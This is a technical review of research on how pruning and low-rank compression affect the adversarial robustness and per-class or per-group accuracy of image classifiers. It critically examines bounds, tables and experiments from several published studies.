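One study trained networks on adversarial examples generated with PGD at a budget of 8/255, pruned them in one round, and retrained them with PGD. On CIFAR-10, only four of the 31 pruned networks were more accurate under 100-step PGD than their dense parents, by at most 0.52 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, 14 of 19 pruned networks were more accurate than their dense parents. The largest gain was from 14.43% to 17.26%, in a ResNet18 with 90% sparsity. These mixed results don't support the study's general claim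 that sparsity improves robustness, and the extra training may account for some of the gains.

Another experiment is more revealing. They pruned a network in several rounds, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained this sparse network adversarially. (A sparse network that does well after such a reset is known as a winning lottery ticket.) They then put the trained weights back into the full network, gave the deleted weights their original random values, and trained everything for another 45 epochs. The table shows the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

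| Sparsity | Sparse network, clean | Sparse network, PGD | Refilled network, clean | Refilled network, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never pruned) | 78.57% | 44.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 80.90% | 45.58% | – | – |
| 60% | 80.05% | 45.56% | – | – |
| 80% | 79.30% | 45.16% | 81.15% | 47.46% |
| 90% | 78.87% | 45.15% | 80.74% | 47.53% |
| 95% | 68.48% | 40.10% | 80.68% | 47.59% |

As sparsity rose from 90% to 95%, the network lost five points of accuracy under PGD and ten points of clean accuracy. Refilling it more than made up for both losses, as expected if reduced capacity caused them. But the refilled networks also beat the dense network that was never pruned by almost three points, with the same number of weights, so their starting point must have mattered too.

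Wang, Liao and colleagues attribute the three-point advantage to the smaller weights of the refilled networks. But when they tested this directly, using a penalty to make a large network's weights sparse, the penalty didn't work. Training in two stages may have helped instead, for instance by letting a small network find a good solution that the large one could then refine. The attack was PGD, so AutoAttack might also have reduced the advantage.

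### Layers that respond unevenly

Some researchers blame the fall at high sparsity on ill-conditioned layers. The condition number κ of a weight matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, or the most it can stretch an input divided by the least. *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space* (2018) pointed out that for a single layer y = Wx,

‖δy‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δx‖ / ‖x‖,

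so a large κ allows a small relative change in the input to cause a large relative change in the output. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, applied this to pruning. They suggest that moderate sparsity helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, and that extreme sparsity hurts by raising the condition number. In the two-by-two example above, deleting the smallest weight raised κ from 1.01 to 2.62.

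A large condition number can be harmless. A layer that multiplies one input by 1 and another by 0.001 has a κ of 1,000, but it never amplifies a change more than a layer that leaves both inputs unchanged. A pruned layer with an empty row has an infinite κ, although the empty row only means that one neuron no longer responds to any input. A large κ is dangerous when the evidence for the correct class lies in a direction the layer transmits weakly and the attacker pushes in a direction it transmits strongly. In the earlier ratio, this shrinks the lead without reducing the Lipschitz constant.

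Feng and colleagues state their link between sparsity and conditioning as a theorem:

L / (2‖W‖) ≤ κ(W).

They argue that pruning shrinks ‖W‖ and so forces the condition number κ upwards. But for the linear layer used in the proof, L can't exceed 2‖W‖, so the left side of the inequality is at most 1. Since κ is always at least 1, the inequality holds for every matrix, dense or sparse, and doesn't force κ to rise.

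Their experiments are more useful than the theorem. They trained a large wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training, with and without a penalty equal to the sum over layers of log(τ + ‖W‖²), where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm and τ is a small constant:

| Sparsity | Penalty | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no | 55.25% | 49.92% |
| 90% | yes | 57.63% | 54.09% |
| 95% | no | 51.37% | 45.61% |
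| 95% | yes | 56.32% | 53.54% |

Going from 90% to 95% sparsity lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.3 points without the penalty and by 0.6 points with it. The number of weights was the same in both cases, so much of the loss at 95% did not come from a hard limit on capacity. The surviving weights could support a more robust network than standard adversarial training had produced.

That doesn't show that conditioning was the cause. Halving every weight in a matrix would lower the penalty without changing the condition number, κ. The penalty resembles weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training. A better test would penalise κ while holding the largest singular value fixed.

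Feng and colleagues also report that moderate sparsity raised their network's accuracy under PGD, from 68.68% when dense to 72.76% at 90% sparsity. In their main results, however, accuracy was only 57.63% for the same architecture, sparsity and type of attack. The training may have differed, since one comparison used PGD training and the other a variant called TRADES. But they don't explain the 15-point gap, so the reported gain from sparsity is hard to rely on.

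Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to testing conditioning, though with a different kind of compression. Their method replaces each large weight matrix with a product of three smaller ones, U, S and V transposed. Because U and V only rotate their inputs, the small middle matrix S sets the singular values. A penalty on S pushes these values towards one another, and so lowers κ. The results below are for UCM, a collection of aerial photographs, under a one-step ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.3:

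| Network | Dense | Compressed | Compressed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
| VGG11 | 39.45% | 28.92% | 32.85% |
| Vision transformer | 89.71% | 62.45% | 69.94% |

Compression removed about 95% of the weights from the VGG networks and 87% from the transformer, and lowered clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The penalty recovered most of VGG16's lost robustness but only 37% of VGG11's and 27% of the transformer's. Uneven layers may therefore cause some of the lost robustness, and the amount seems to vary with the architecture.

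Even for VGG16, the experiment can't separate the effect of conditioning from that of the Lipschitz constant. In one layer that Schotthöfer and colleagues examined, compression raised κ from 1.97 to 3.38, but it also raised the largest singular value from 1.86 to 2.78. An attacker could therefore shift that layer's output about 50% farther with the same change to its input, which might have lowered robustness regardless of the smallest singular value. The experiment also used a single-step attack, and a stronger attack might show a different recovery.

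## Structured pruning and the concentration of sensitivity in a few directions

Structured pruning is easiest when a layer's output depends mostly on a few of its neurons or filters, so engineers often train a network to have this property before they prune it. Barsbey and colleagues argue that such training makes networks easier to fool because it concentrates a layer's weight in a few neurons or directions. An attacker who targets them can change the layer's output more with the same perturbation budget. The argument also applies to low-rank compression, which keeps a few directions of each layer instead of a few neurons.

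### Two layers with the same total weight

A layer stretches some changes to its input more than others. The singular values of its weight matrix measure the stretch along a set of perpendicular input directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so two layers can have the same Frobenius norm and very different singular values.

Two linear layers whose 4 × 4 diagonal weight matrices both have a Frobenius norm of 2 can differ in their worst-case sensitivity. If the first has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), an ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.1 in any direction changes the output by 0.1. If the second has singular values (2, 0, 0, 0), it is much easier to compress, since three of its four neurons always output zero. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the last three coordinates has no effect on this layer, but one along the first coordinate changes the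 output by 0.2. For perturbations of length 0.1 in random directions, the root-mean-square output change is 0.1 in both layers, but an attacker can choose the direction that produces 0.2 in the second.

Stretching a perturbation more doesn't always make a network easier to fool, because the layer may stretch the image just as much. If the image is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second layer doubles both the image and the perturbation. If the image is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), both layers give an output of length 1, but the perturbation is 10% of that length in the first layer and 20% in the second.

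### Measuring compressibility

Barsbey and colleagues call a vector θ (q, k, ε)-compressible if

‖θ − θ_k‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ ε,

where θ_k keeps the k largest entries of θ by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. Here ε is the approximation error, and δ stands for the perturbation budget. For neuron compressibility, θ lists the ℓ1 norm of each row of the weight matrix, since each row holds one neuron's weights. The same definition works for filters once their weights are written out as rows. For spectral compressibility, θ lists the singular values.

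The error ε doesn't show how evenly the k largest entries share the total. Barsbey and colleagues compare the vectors (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1). With q = 1 and k = 2, both have an error of 2/14, or about 0.14, but the first depends mostly on a single entry. They therefore add a spread term β, defined by

k-th largest entry = (1 − β) × largest entry.

The spread is 0.8 for the first vector and 0 for the second.

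### Bounds for a layer and for a network

An operator norm is the most a layer can stretch a change to its input. For ℓ2 changes it is the largest singular value, ‖W‖₂. For ℓ∞ changes it is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row, ‖W‖∞. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − ε_ν)/(1 − β_ν) · (√(h·k_r) + h·ε_r)/k_ν · ‖W‖_F,

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε_σ)/(1 − β_σ) · √h/k_σ · ‖W‖_F.

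The subscript ν refers to the row norms, σ to the singular values, and r to the weights within each row. Both bounds rise when fewer rows or singular values dominate (a smaller k), when they account for more of the total (a smaller ε), or when they are less equal (a larger β). The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F must appear separately because doubling every weight doubles the layer's stretch but leaves its compressibility unchanged.

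For the matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), taking k = 4 gives a bound of 1, which is exact. For (2, 0, 0, 0), taking k = 1 gives a bound of 4, although ‖W‖₂ is 2. The Frobenius norm, which ignores compressibility, is always an upper limit on ‖W‖₂ and equals 2 here, so the new bound is looser. The same happens in a layer of 400 neurons if fewer than 20 roughly equal singular values account for nearly all the total.

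A lower bound in the paper's appendix supports the argument better:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·ε_σ²)/k_σ) · ‖W‖_F.

The formula gives exactly 1 and 2 for the two matrices. If a layer keeps its Frobenius norm while a few singular values come to dominate, its maximum stretch must rise. But the guarantee applies only to very compressible layers. With 400 neurons, the discarded singular values must add up to less than 5% of the total for the formula to give a useful limit.

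The simplest bound on how much a whole network can amplify a perturbation is the product of its layers' operator norms. This assumes that each layer's strongest output lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose two layers each have one singular value of 2 and the rest zero, and ignore the ReLU units between them. A perturbation of 0.1 can grow to 0.2 and then 0.4 if these directions line up, but the second layer removes it entirely if they are perpendicular.

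Barsbey and colleagues correct for this with an interlayer alignment term A(l) for layers l and l + 1:

L̂ = (product of the layer bounds) × (product of the alignment terms).

For ℓ2 attacks, the alignment term is

A₂(l) = max over D of ‖√Σ_{l+1} · V_{l+1}ᵀ · D · U_l · √Σ_l‖₂ / √(‖W_{l+1}‖₂ · ‖W_l‖₂) + R₂.

The columns of U_l are the strongest output directions of layer l, and those of V_{l+1} are the input directions that the next layer stretches most. Σ holds the k dominant singular values, and D uses ones and zeros to mark which ReLU units are on. The remainder R₂ vanishes as ε approaches zero, and the whole term can be capped at 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, the term compares ‖W_{l+1}DW_l‖∞, computed from the dominant rows, with the product of the two layers' norms. The term applies only to non-overlapping pairs of layers.

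The final result concerns a classifier with two classes and logistic loss. If F is its average loss on clean inputs and F_adv its average loss under the worst attack with budget δ, then

F_adv ≤ F + δ · L̂ · ‖C‖,

where C holds the weights of the last layer, measured by the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks. With a budget of 0.1, a network bound of 4 and last-layer weights of norm 1, an attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.4.

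This bound rises with structured compressibility, whereas Guo and colleagues' bound for random masks falls with sparsity. The two results are compatible because random deletion doesn't concentrate a layer's weight in particular neurons.

### Making networks compressible on purpose

Most of the experiments test attacks on unpruned networks that differ in compressibility, which separates the effect of concentration from any damage done by pruning. In the simplest test, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons on MNIST. They added a nuclear-norm penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the singular values and pushes small ones towards zero. They also reset the layer's Frobenius norm to the same value after every training step, so the penalty could change the relative sizes of the singular values but not shrink the weights overall.

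As the penalty increased, the network kept its clean accuracy under heavier truncation of its singular values, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and moved the hidden features farther relative to their original size. This larger relative movement rules out the harmless case in which a layer stretches the image and the perturbation equally.

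A similar pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the mechanism more clearly. Over 100 images, attacks on the ordinary network used all of the 20 leading singular directions, while attacks on the compressible one concentrated on a few. In one example, PGD converged on a strong direction within six steps. A black-box attack that estimates the gradient from random queries took about 200 steps to find such a direction.

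The pattern also held in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. They made its neurons compressible with group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows towards zero, and its singular values compressible by building each layer from low-rank factors. Both kinds of compressibility lowered robust accuracy. They repeated the tests with ResNet18, and with two other convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their main attack was AutoPGD, the improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack. For ResNet18, they saw the same pattern with the full AutoAttack and with the gradient-free Square Attack alone, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result.

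The decline wasn't always steady. ResNet18 and a wide residual network became slightly more robust under a light neuron penalty and lost robustness only under heavier ones. Raising the learning rate also improved ℓ∞ robustness at first, but the benefit disappeared once the rows became more compressible, even without a penalty for compressibility.

The clearest published figures come from two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN with increasing amounts of group lasso. They used an ℓ∞ attack budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

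| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so a general decline in quality can't explain the result. Barsbey and colleagues also report that Swin's gap in loss grows from 0.505 to 0.792, but these values equal clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so they aren't independent evidence.

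They chose the small budget to avoid a floor effect. A ViT trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples kept 11.1% accuracy at 2/255 but only 0.2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255. The paper uses these figures to argue that its findings hold at other budgets. But the figures come from a table that varies the share of adversarial examples in training, not compressibility, so they support only the choice of a small budget.

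Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still easier to fool at the full budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The vulnerability also carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with a neuron penalty, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer for CIFAR-10. Networks that had been more compressible on the first task were less robust on the second. They found the same when they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on captioned photographs and then tested it on ImageNet classes without further training. Adapting a compressible model to a new task could therefore produce a model that is also easier to fool.

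### What pruning adds

Deleting a neuron can't raise ‖W‖∞, because the largest remaining row was already in the layer. Truncating the smallest singular values can't raise ‖W‖₂ either, because the largest singular value stays the same. Deleting individual weights, by contrast, can raise ‖W‖₂. The pruned network's extra sensitivity arises during training, although pruning can still reduce the correct class's lead.

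Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18s, one of them trained with a penalty that encourages compressible neurons. The penalised network never matched the clean or robust accuracy that the other had before pruning. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary network's accuracy fell much faster, and the penalised network overtook it on both measures. Training for compressibility may therefore produce a more robust network when heavy pruning is necessary, even though it lowers the robustness of the unpruned network.

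Barsbey and colleagues pruned an adversarially trained ResNet18 that had no compressibility penalty, then fine-tuned it until it stopped improving on clean validation images. After this fine-tuning, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy as pruning increased. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned on adversarial examples, which suggests that it did not arise just because fine-tuning on clean images undid some of the adversarial training. They attribute the loss of robustness to a growing imbalance between the surviving filters, but lost capacity could also explain it, since robustness needs more capacity than clean accuracy.

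### How far the bound explains the results

Like the earlier upper bounds, this one can rise without the network becoming more vulnerable, so the theory needs support from measurements. Barsbey and colleagues compared the bound with the measured gap between adversarial and clean loss. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the rank of the hidden layers. The bound and the gap had a correlation of 0.947, although the bound was about ten times as large.

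A correlation this high shows that the bound orders these networks well by the size of the gap, but it does not establish what causes the gap. The experiment deliberately varied only the rank, so any quantity that changes steadily with rank would also correlate with the gap, and rank itself might predict the gap nearly as well as the bound does. Lower rank also reduces capacity, which could make a network easier to fool without any concentration of sensitivity. The alignment terms showed no consistent trend, so the bound's predictive success probably came mostly from the layer norms.

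Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason not to rely on layer norms. They found that adversarially trained convolutional networks had layer norms at least as large as those of ordinary networks, and that penalizing the norms could slightly reduce robustness. They also proved that, under a mild assumption, a robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. For example, a classifier might separate inputs near −1 from inputs near 1 with a score that jumps steeply at 0. Its Lipschitz constant is huge, but an attacker still has to move an input by about 1 to change the predicted label.

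Barsbey and colleagues partly answer this objection by measuring sensitivity near real images. For 1,000 test images, they divided the change in the hidden features by the length of the adversarial perturbation. Both the average and the maximum of this ratio rose with the bound. In these networks, at least, some of the steep regions were near the data.

The experiments that control the scale of the weights are better evidence than the correlation. A penalty that simply enlarged the weights would raise the layer norms for a reason unrelated to compressibility, and fixing the Frobenius norm rules this out for the fully connected networks. For ResNet18, Barsbey and colleagues used ordinary weight decay and penalised the ratio of the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm of the row norms, which doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. With standard group lasso, which also shrinks the weights,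 robustness rose slightly at very low penalties before it fell. These controls make concentration a likely cause of the lost robustness, though they don't hold the correct class's lead constant.

### Low-rank networks

In an earlier study of low-rank networks, *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion using the condition number. They trained LeNet5 on MNIST with 80% of its weights removed, using three existing low-rank methods, and found that the condition numbers of its layers grew far more than in the dense network. They suggest that some singular values become very large to make up for the missing weights.

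Their remedy, CondLR, keeps each layer as a product USVᵀ and adjusts the singular values of the small matrix S after every training step. It computes their root mean square s and moves any values outside a narrow band around s to the edge of the band. This keeps the condition number at or below 1 + τ, where τ is a tolerance the engineer chooses. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a budget of 0.006, or about 1.5/255. Cayley SGD makes all the singular values in each layer equal without compressing it.

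| Training method | Weights removed | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, dense | 0% | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Cayley SGD, dense | 0% | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.06% | 32.34% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 50% | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| CondLR, τ = 0 | 80% | 90.54% | 42.37% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.63% | 37.60% |

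Plain low-rank training lowered accuracy under attack much more than clean accuracy, and CondLR recovered much of the loss. But robustness didn't closely track the condition number. Cayley SGD gave every layer a condition number of 1, yet its network was no more robust than the ordinary dense one. Letting the singular values differ slightly (τ = 0.1) raised robust accuracy by more than ten points with half the weights removed, but lowered it by almost five with 80% removed. Some of these differences might disappear under a PGD attack.

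More basically, the condition number can miss amplification in low-rank layers. Savostianova and colleagues divide the largest singular value by the smallest nonzero one, so matrices with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a condition number of 1. Their theory implies that neither matrix can increase the size of a perturbation relative to the image. But with the image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the second matrix doubled the perturbation's relative size, from 10% to 20%. The theory's bound fails here because the layer discards most of the image. It holds only for inputs that lie entirely in the directions the layer keeps. Barsbey and colleagues' measure distinguishes the two matrices because it accounts for how many singular values are nonzero.

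Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite result, that low rank helps, in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They combined a nuclear-norm penalty with penalties that encourage sparse weights and reported much better robustness, though still less than adversarial training gives. They also found that adversarial training made the weight matrices sparser and closer to low rank.

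Weight scale may explain part of the disagreement. Langenberg and colleagues' penalties can shrink the weights as well as concentrate them, whereas Barsbey and colleagues held the Frobenius norm fixed in their nuclear-norm experiment. Low rank itself can also help if it removes directions that no image uses, since weights in those directions help only the attacker. Langenberg and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers whose data lie in a subspace, and Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that compression may help in this way. Low-rank training can therefore improve or reduce robustness, depending on whether it removes directions that only attackers use or amplifies those that remain.

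The measured effect of compression also depends on the attack. Schotthöfer and colleagues tested VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with about 94% of its weights removed by low-rank training. Under one-step ℓ2 FGSM with a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell from 34.97% for the dense network to 28.74% for the low-rank one. Under the Mixup attack with a budget of 0.1, it rose from 37.36% to 59.88%. Their penalty for uneven singular values raised the low-rank network's accuracy to 32.77% under FGSM and 84.80% under Mixup. The budgets aren't directly comparable, but differences this large suggest that Mixup may simply work poorly on low-rank networks.

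### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a network misclassify many different images. An attacker can compute it in advance, which makes it practical against cameras and other devices that constantly process new images. If compression creates a few directions that a network amplifies for almost any input, compression should make universal perturbations more effective.

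Barsbey and colleagues tested this in fully connected networks by making some more compressible at a fixed Frobenius norm and raising the Frobenius norm of others without making their rows sparser. Both changes made the networks easier to fool with perturbations designed for individual images, but only greater compressibility made them easier to fool with universal perturbations. ResNet18 showed the same difference. Larger weights alone therefore don't explain the effect, and this result supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than the correlation with the bound does. Training against universal perturbations also reduced the spread β much more than ordinary adversarial training did, as expected if these perturbations exploit a few dominant filters.

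Mild structured pruning doesn't necessarily have this effect. Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) used PGD to compute universal perturbations for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*. They removed either 10% of the filters in each layer during training or the least active 30% of the neurons in one block after training. At ℓ∞ budgets between 2/255 and 12/255, the pruned networks were about as robust as the dense ones overall.

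The results of targeted attacks, in which the perturbation must produce a particular wrong class, differed by dataset. On CIFAR-10, pruning filters during training made these attacks less successful for seven of the ten classes, while on SVHN it made the network slightly easier to fool. The CIFAR-10 comparison is hard to interpret because the pruned network had only 79.51% clean accuracy, compared with 94.02% for the dense one. The pruning was also too light to test what happens when a few filters dominate each layer.

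### Reducing the concentration

The terms in the bounds suggest several remedies. One is to base the number of filters pruned from each layer on the approximation error. Suppose one layer's filters have norms 10, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another's have norms 3, 3, 3 and 2. With an error limit of 0.1, the first layer can lose three filters and the second none, whereas a uniform 50% rule would remove two from each. Barsbey and colleagues adjusted the error limit until the network reached the desired size. They also reduced the spread of filter norms by adding a training penalty on differences between the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer.

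These changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. The gain in clean accuracy suggests that part of the benefit came from avoiding bottlenecks, since uniform pruning can damage a layer that has few filters to spare. In a separate experiment, Barsbey and colleagues penalised the alignment between one layer's strongest output directions and the next layer's strongest input directions. This also made compressible networks more robust, though they say the computation needs some work to be practical. Two existing methods for robust structured pruning, HARP and grouped kernel pruning, produced smaller ℓ∞ operator norms than ordinary pruning, although neither targets them.

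Unstructured sparsity may also help against ℓ∞ attacks. The bound for these attacks includes k_r, which makes the bound smaller when each row has fewer large weights. The ℓ2 bound has no such term. For example, a neuron with 100 weights of 0.1 and a neuron with a single weight of 1 both have an ℓ2 norm of 1, but an ℓ∞ attacker who can change every input by 0.01 can change the first neuron's sum by 0.1 and the second's by only 0.01.

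Experiments in the paper's appendix agree with this prediction. An ℓ1 penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from neuron compressibility under ℓ∞ attacks, but it didn't reduce the harm from spectral compressibility under ℓ2 attacks. The penalty also shrinks the weights, so the benefit may not come entirely from sparsity. The result also doesn't mean that extreme unstructured pruning is safe, because the bounds don't include the margin between the correct class's score and the others.

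## Which inputs a pruned network gets wrong, and which attacks carry over from the dense one

Pruning changes the correct class's lead over the other classes by a different amount for each image, so a pruned network can be as accurate as its dense parent and still get different images wrong. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) counted these changes on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. One of their pruned networks, a VGG-16 at 90% sparsity, had a clean accuracy of 74.88%, and its parent had 74.83%. But 853 images changed between right and wrong, with the pruned network misclassifying 424 that its parent had classified correctly and correctly classifying 429 that its parent had missed.

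### Three robust pruning methods under AutoAttack

The VGG-16 was one of twelve networks that Piras and colleagues made with three methods, ATMC, ADMM and HYDRA, all of which combine pruning with adversarial training. The developers of these methods had measured robustness mainly with PGD. Piras and colleagues attacked the networks again with an extended version of AutoAttack, using 1,000 test images:

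| Method and network | 90% sparsity, reported | 90% sparsity, AutoAttack | 95% sparsity, reported | 95% sparsity, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 43.78% | 38.20% | 43.24% | 36.30% |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 41.83% | 36.90% | 42.75% | 35.70% |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 43.37% | 44.07% | 44.17% | 43.00% |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 43.56% | 40.50% | 43.96% | 38.20% |
| HYDRA, WideResNet-28-4 | 55.20% | 52.80% | 54.20% | 50.90% |
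| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 49.50% | 46.70% | 48.70% | 45.10% |

Robust accuracy was lower than reported in eleven of the twelve cases, by as much as 7.05 points. (The paper lists a drop of 2.23 points for ATMC's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, but its figures differ by 4.93.) Some of the robustness lost to sparsity also didn't show up under the weaker attacks. When sparsity rises from 90% to 95%, all six networks lose between 1.1 and 2.3 points under AutoAttack, although three of them seem to become more robust by the reported figures. Each loss is small for a test of 1,000 images, though the losses are consistent across all six networks.

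Piras and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on the dense parents, so we can't tell whether PGD overestimates the robustness of pruned networks more than that of dense ones. They later tested many more methods in their 2024 benchmark.

### Distance to the dense network's boundary

To find out which images had changed, Piras and colleagues measured each one's distance from the dense network's decision boundary. They used the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which, like DeepFool, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer, and took the size of that change as the distance. For images the dense network already got wrong, they measured the smallest change that altered the wrong answer.

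They then compared the images that pruning had lost with those that both networks classified correctly. If we pick one image at random from each set, the lost one is closer to the dense network's boundary with a probability of 89.4% to 95.5%, depending on the network. Chance would give 50%. Distance was a weaker guide to the images that pruning had corrected. The probability that a corrected image was closer to the boundary than one that both networks got wrong was 63.9% to 79.6%.

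Distance still ranks images better than it identifies the ones that will fail, because so few fail. HYDRA's WideResNet at 90% sparsity lost 3.17% of the test images and kept 82.18%. Suppose a distance cutoff flags 90% of the lost images and 10% of the kept ones, which is roughly what a ranking this good allows. The cutoff would then flag lost images making up 2.9% of the test set and kept images making up 8.2%, so about three in four warnings would be false.

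Some of these changes may have little to do with pruning, because any further training can change how a network classifies an image close to the decision boundary. A dense network given the same fine-tuning would have been a useful control.

An image that the network misclassifies only after pruning was usually so close to the decision boundary that an attacker could already have pushed it across. Losing it lowers clean accuracy but often leaves robust accuracy unchanged. Pruning's effect on robust accuracy depends more on images that lie slightly farther from the boundary than the attacker's budget. If pruning shrinks an image's distance from 9/255 to 7/255, the network still classifies it correctly, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can now succeed. Piras and colleagues counted errors on clean images, so they didn't track these cases. Repeating their count on attacked images would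 include them.

### Why some groups lose more than others

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, studied the same unevenness for groups of inputs, such as photographs of people from one ethnic group. Let θ be the dense network's weights and θ̄ the pruned ones, with zeros for those deleted. The rise R(a) in the average loss on group a satisfies

R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖θ̄ − θ‖ + ½ λ(H_a) · ‖θ̄ − θ‖² + a third-order remainder,

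where g_a is the gradient of the group's loss with respect to the weights, and λ(H_a) is the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Suppose pruning moves the weights by a distance of 0.5. A group with a gradient of length 0.1 and a curvature of 2 has a limit of 0.30, ignoring the remainder. A group with a gradient of 0.4 and a curvature of 6 has a limit of 0.95.

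Smaller groups tend to have longer average gradients. Training settles where the total gradient is close to zero, so with two groups, the average gradients nearly cancel when each is weighted by group size. If one group has 900 examples and the other has 100, the smaller group's average gradient is about nine times as long.

Curvature depends partly on how close the examples are to the decision boundary. For a classifier with two classes whose output f is a probability,

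λ(H_a) ≤ average over the group of [ f(1 − f) · ‖∇f‖² + |f − y| · λ(∇²f) ],

where y is the correct label, 0 or 1, and the derivatives are again with respect to the weights. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A group that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore tends to have a low limit.

Tran and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to a ResNet-18 that classified faces by ethnicity. In their data, the largest group, labelled White, had 42% of the images and the smallest, labelled Others, had 7%. As sparsity increased, accuracy on the largest group held steady or improved, while accuracy on the smallest fell sharply. The bound can't explain the improvement, since it only rises as pruning removes more weights. It is also least reliable at high sparsity, because it is an expansion around the dense network's weights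 and the remainder grows as pruning moves the weights farther from their original values.

Training the networks to have the same loss on every group reduced the unevenness, but it could also lower overall accuracy. In one test at 90% sparsity, applying the method after pruning narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 points to 5 and reduced overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%.

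The factor f(1 − f) measures only the network's confidence, so the theorem doesn't establish how easily an attacker can fool the network. A network can be 99% sure of an image and still get it wrong after a tiny change to the pixels. Piras and colleagues measured how far an image's pixels must move to reach the boundary. Tran and colleagues suggest that pruning's effects on fairness and robustness may be connected, but leave the question to later research.

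### Classes and images that pruning affects most

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, a 2019 study by Sara Hooker and colleagues, provided some of the first evidence that pruning harms accuracy unevenly. They trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each sparsity level, using Zhu and Gupta's gradual magnitude pruning, to separate the effect of pruning from random differences between training runs. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images, which they call pruning-identified exemplars, for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differs from that among the 30 dense ones.

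| Sparsity | 0% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 76.68% | 76.46% | 75.87% | 75.02% | 72.60% |
| Classes significantly affected | – | 68 | 170 | 372 | 637 |
| Pruning-identified exemplars | – | 1,819 | 2,193 | 3,073 | 5,136 |

At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell by four points, but the change in 637 classes differed significantly from the average. Some of these classes did relatively well, though the losses were larger than the gains.

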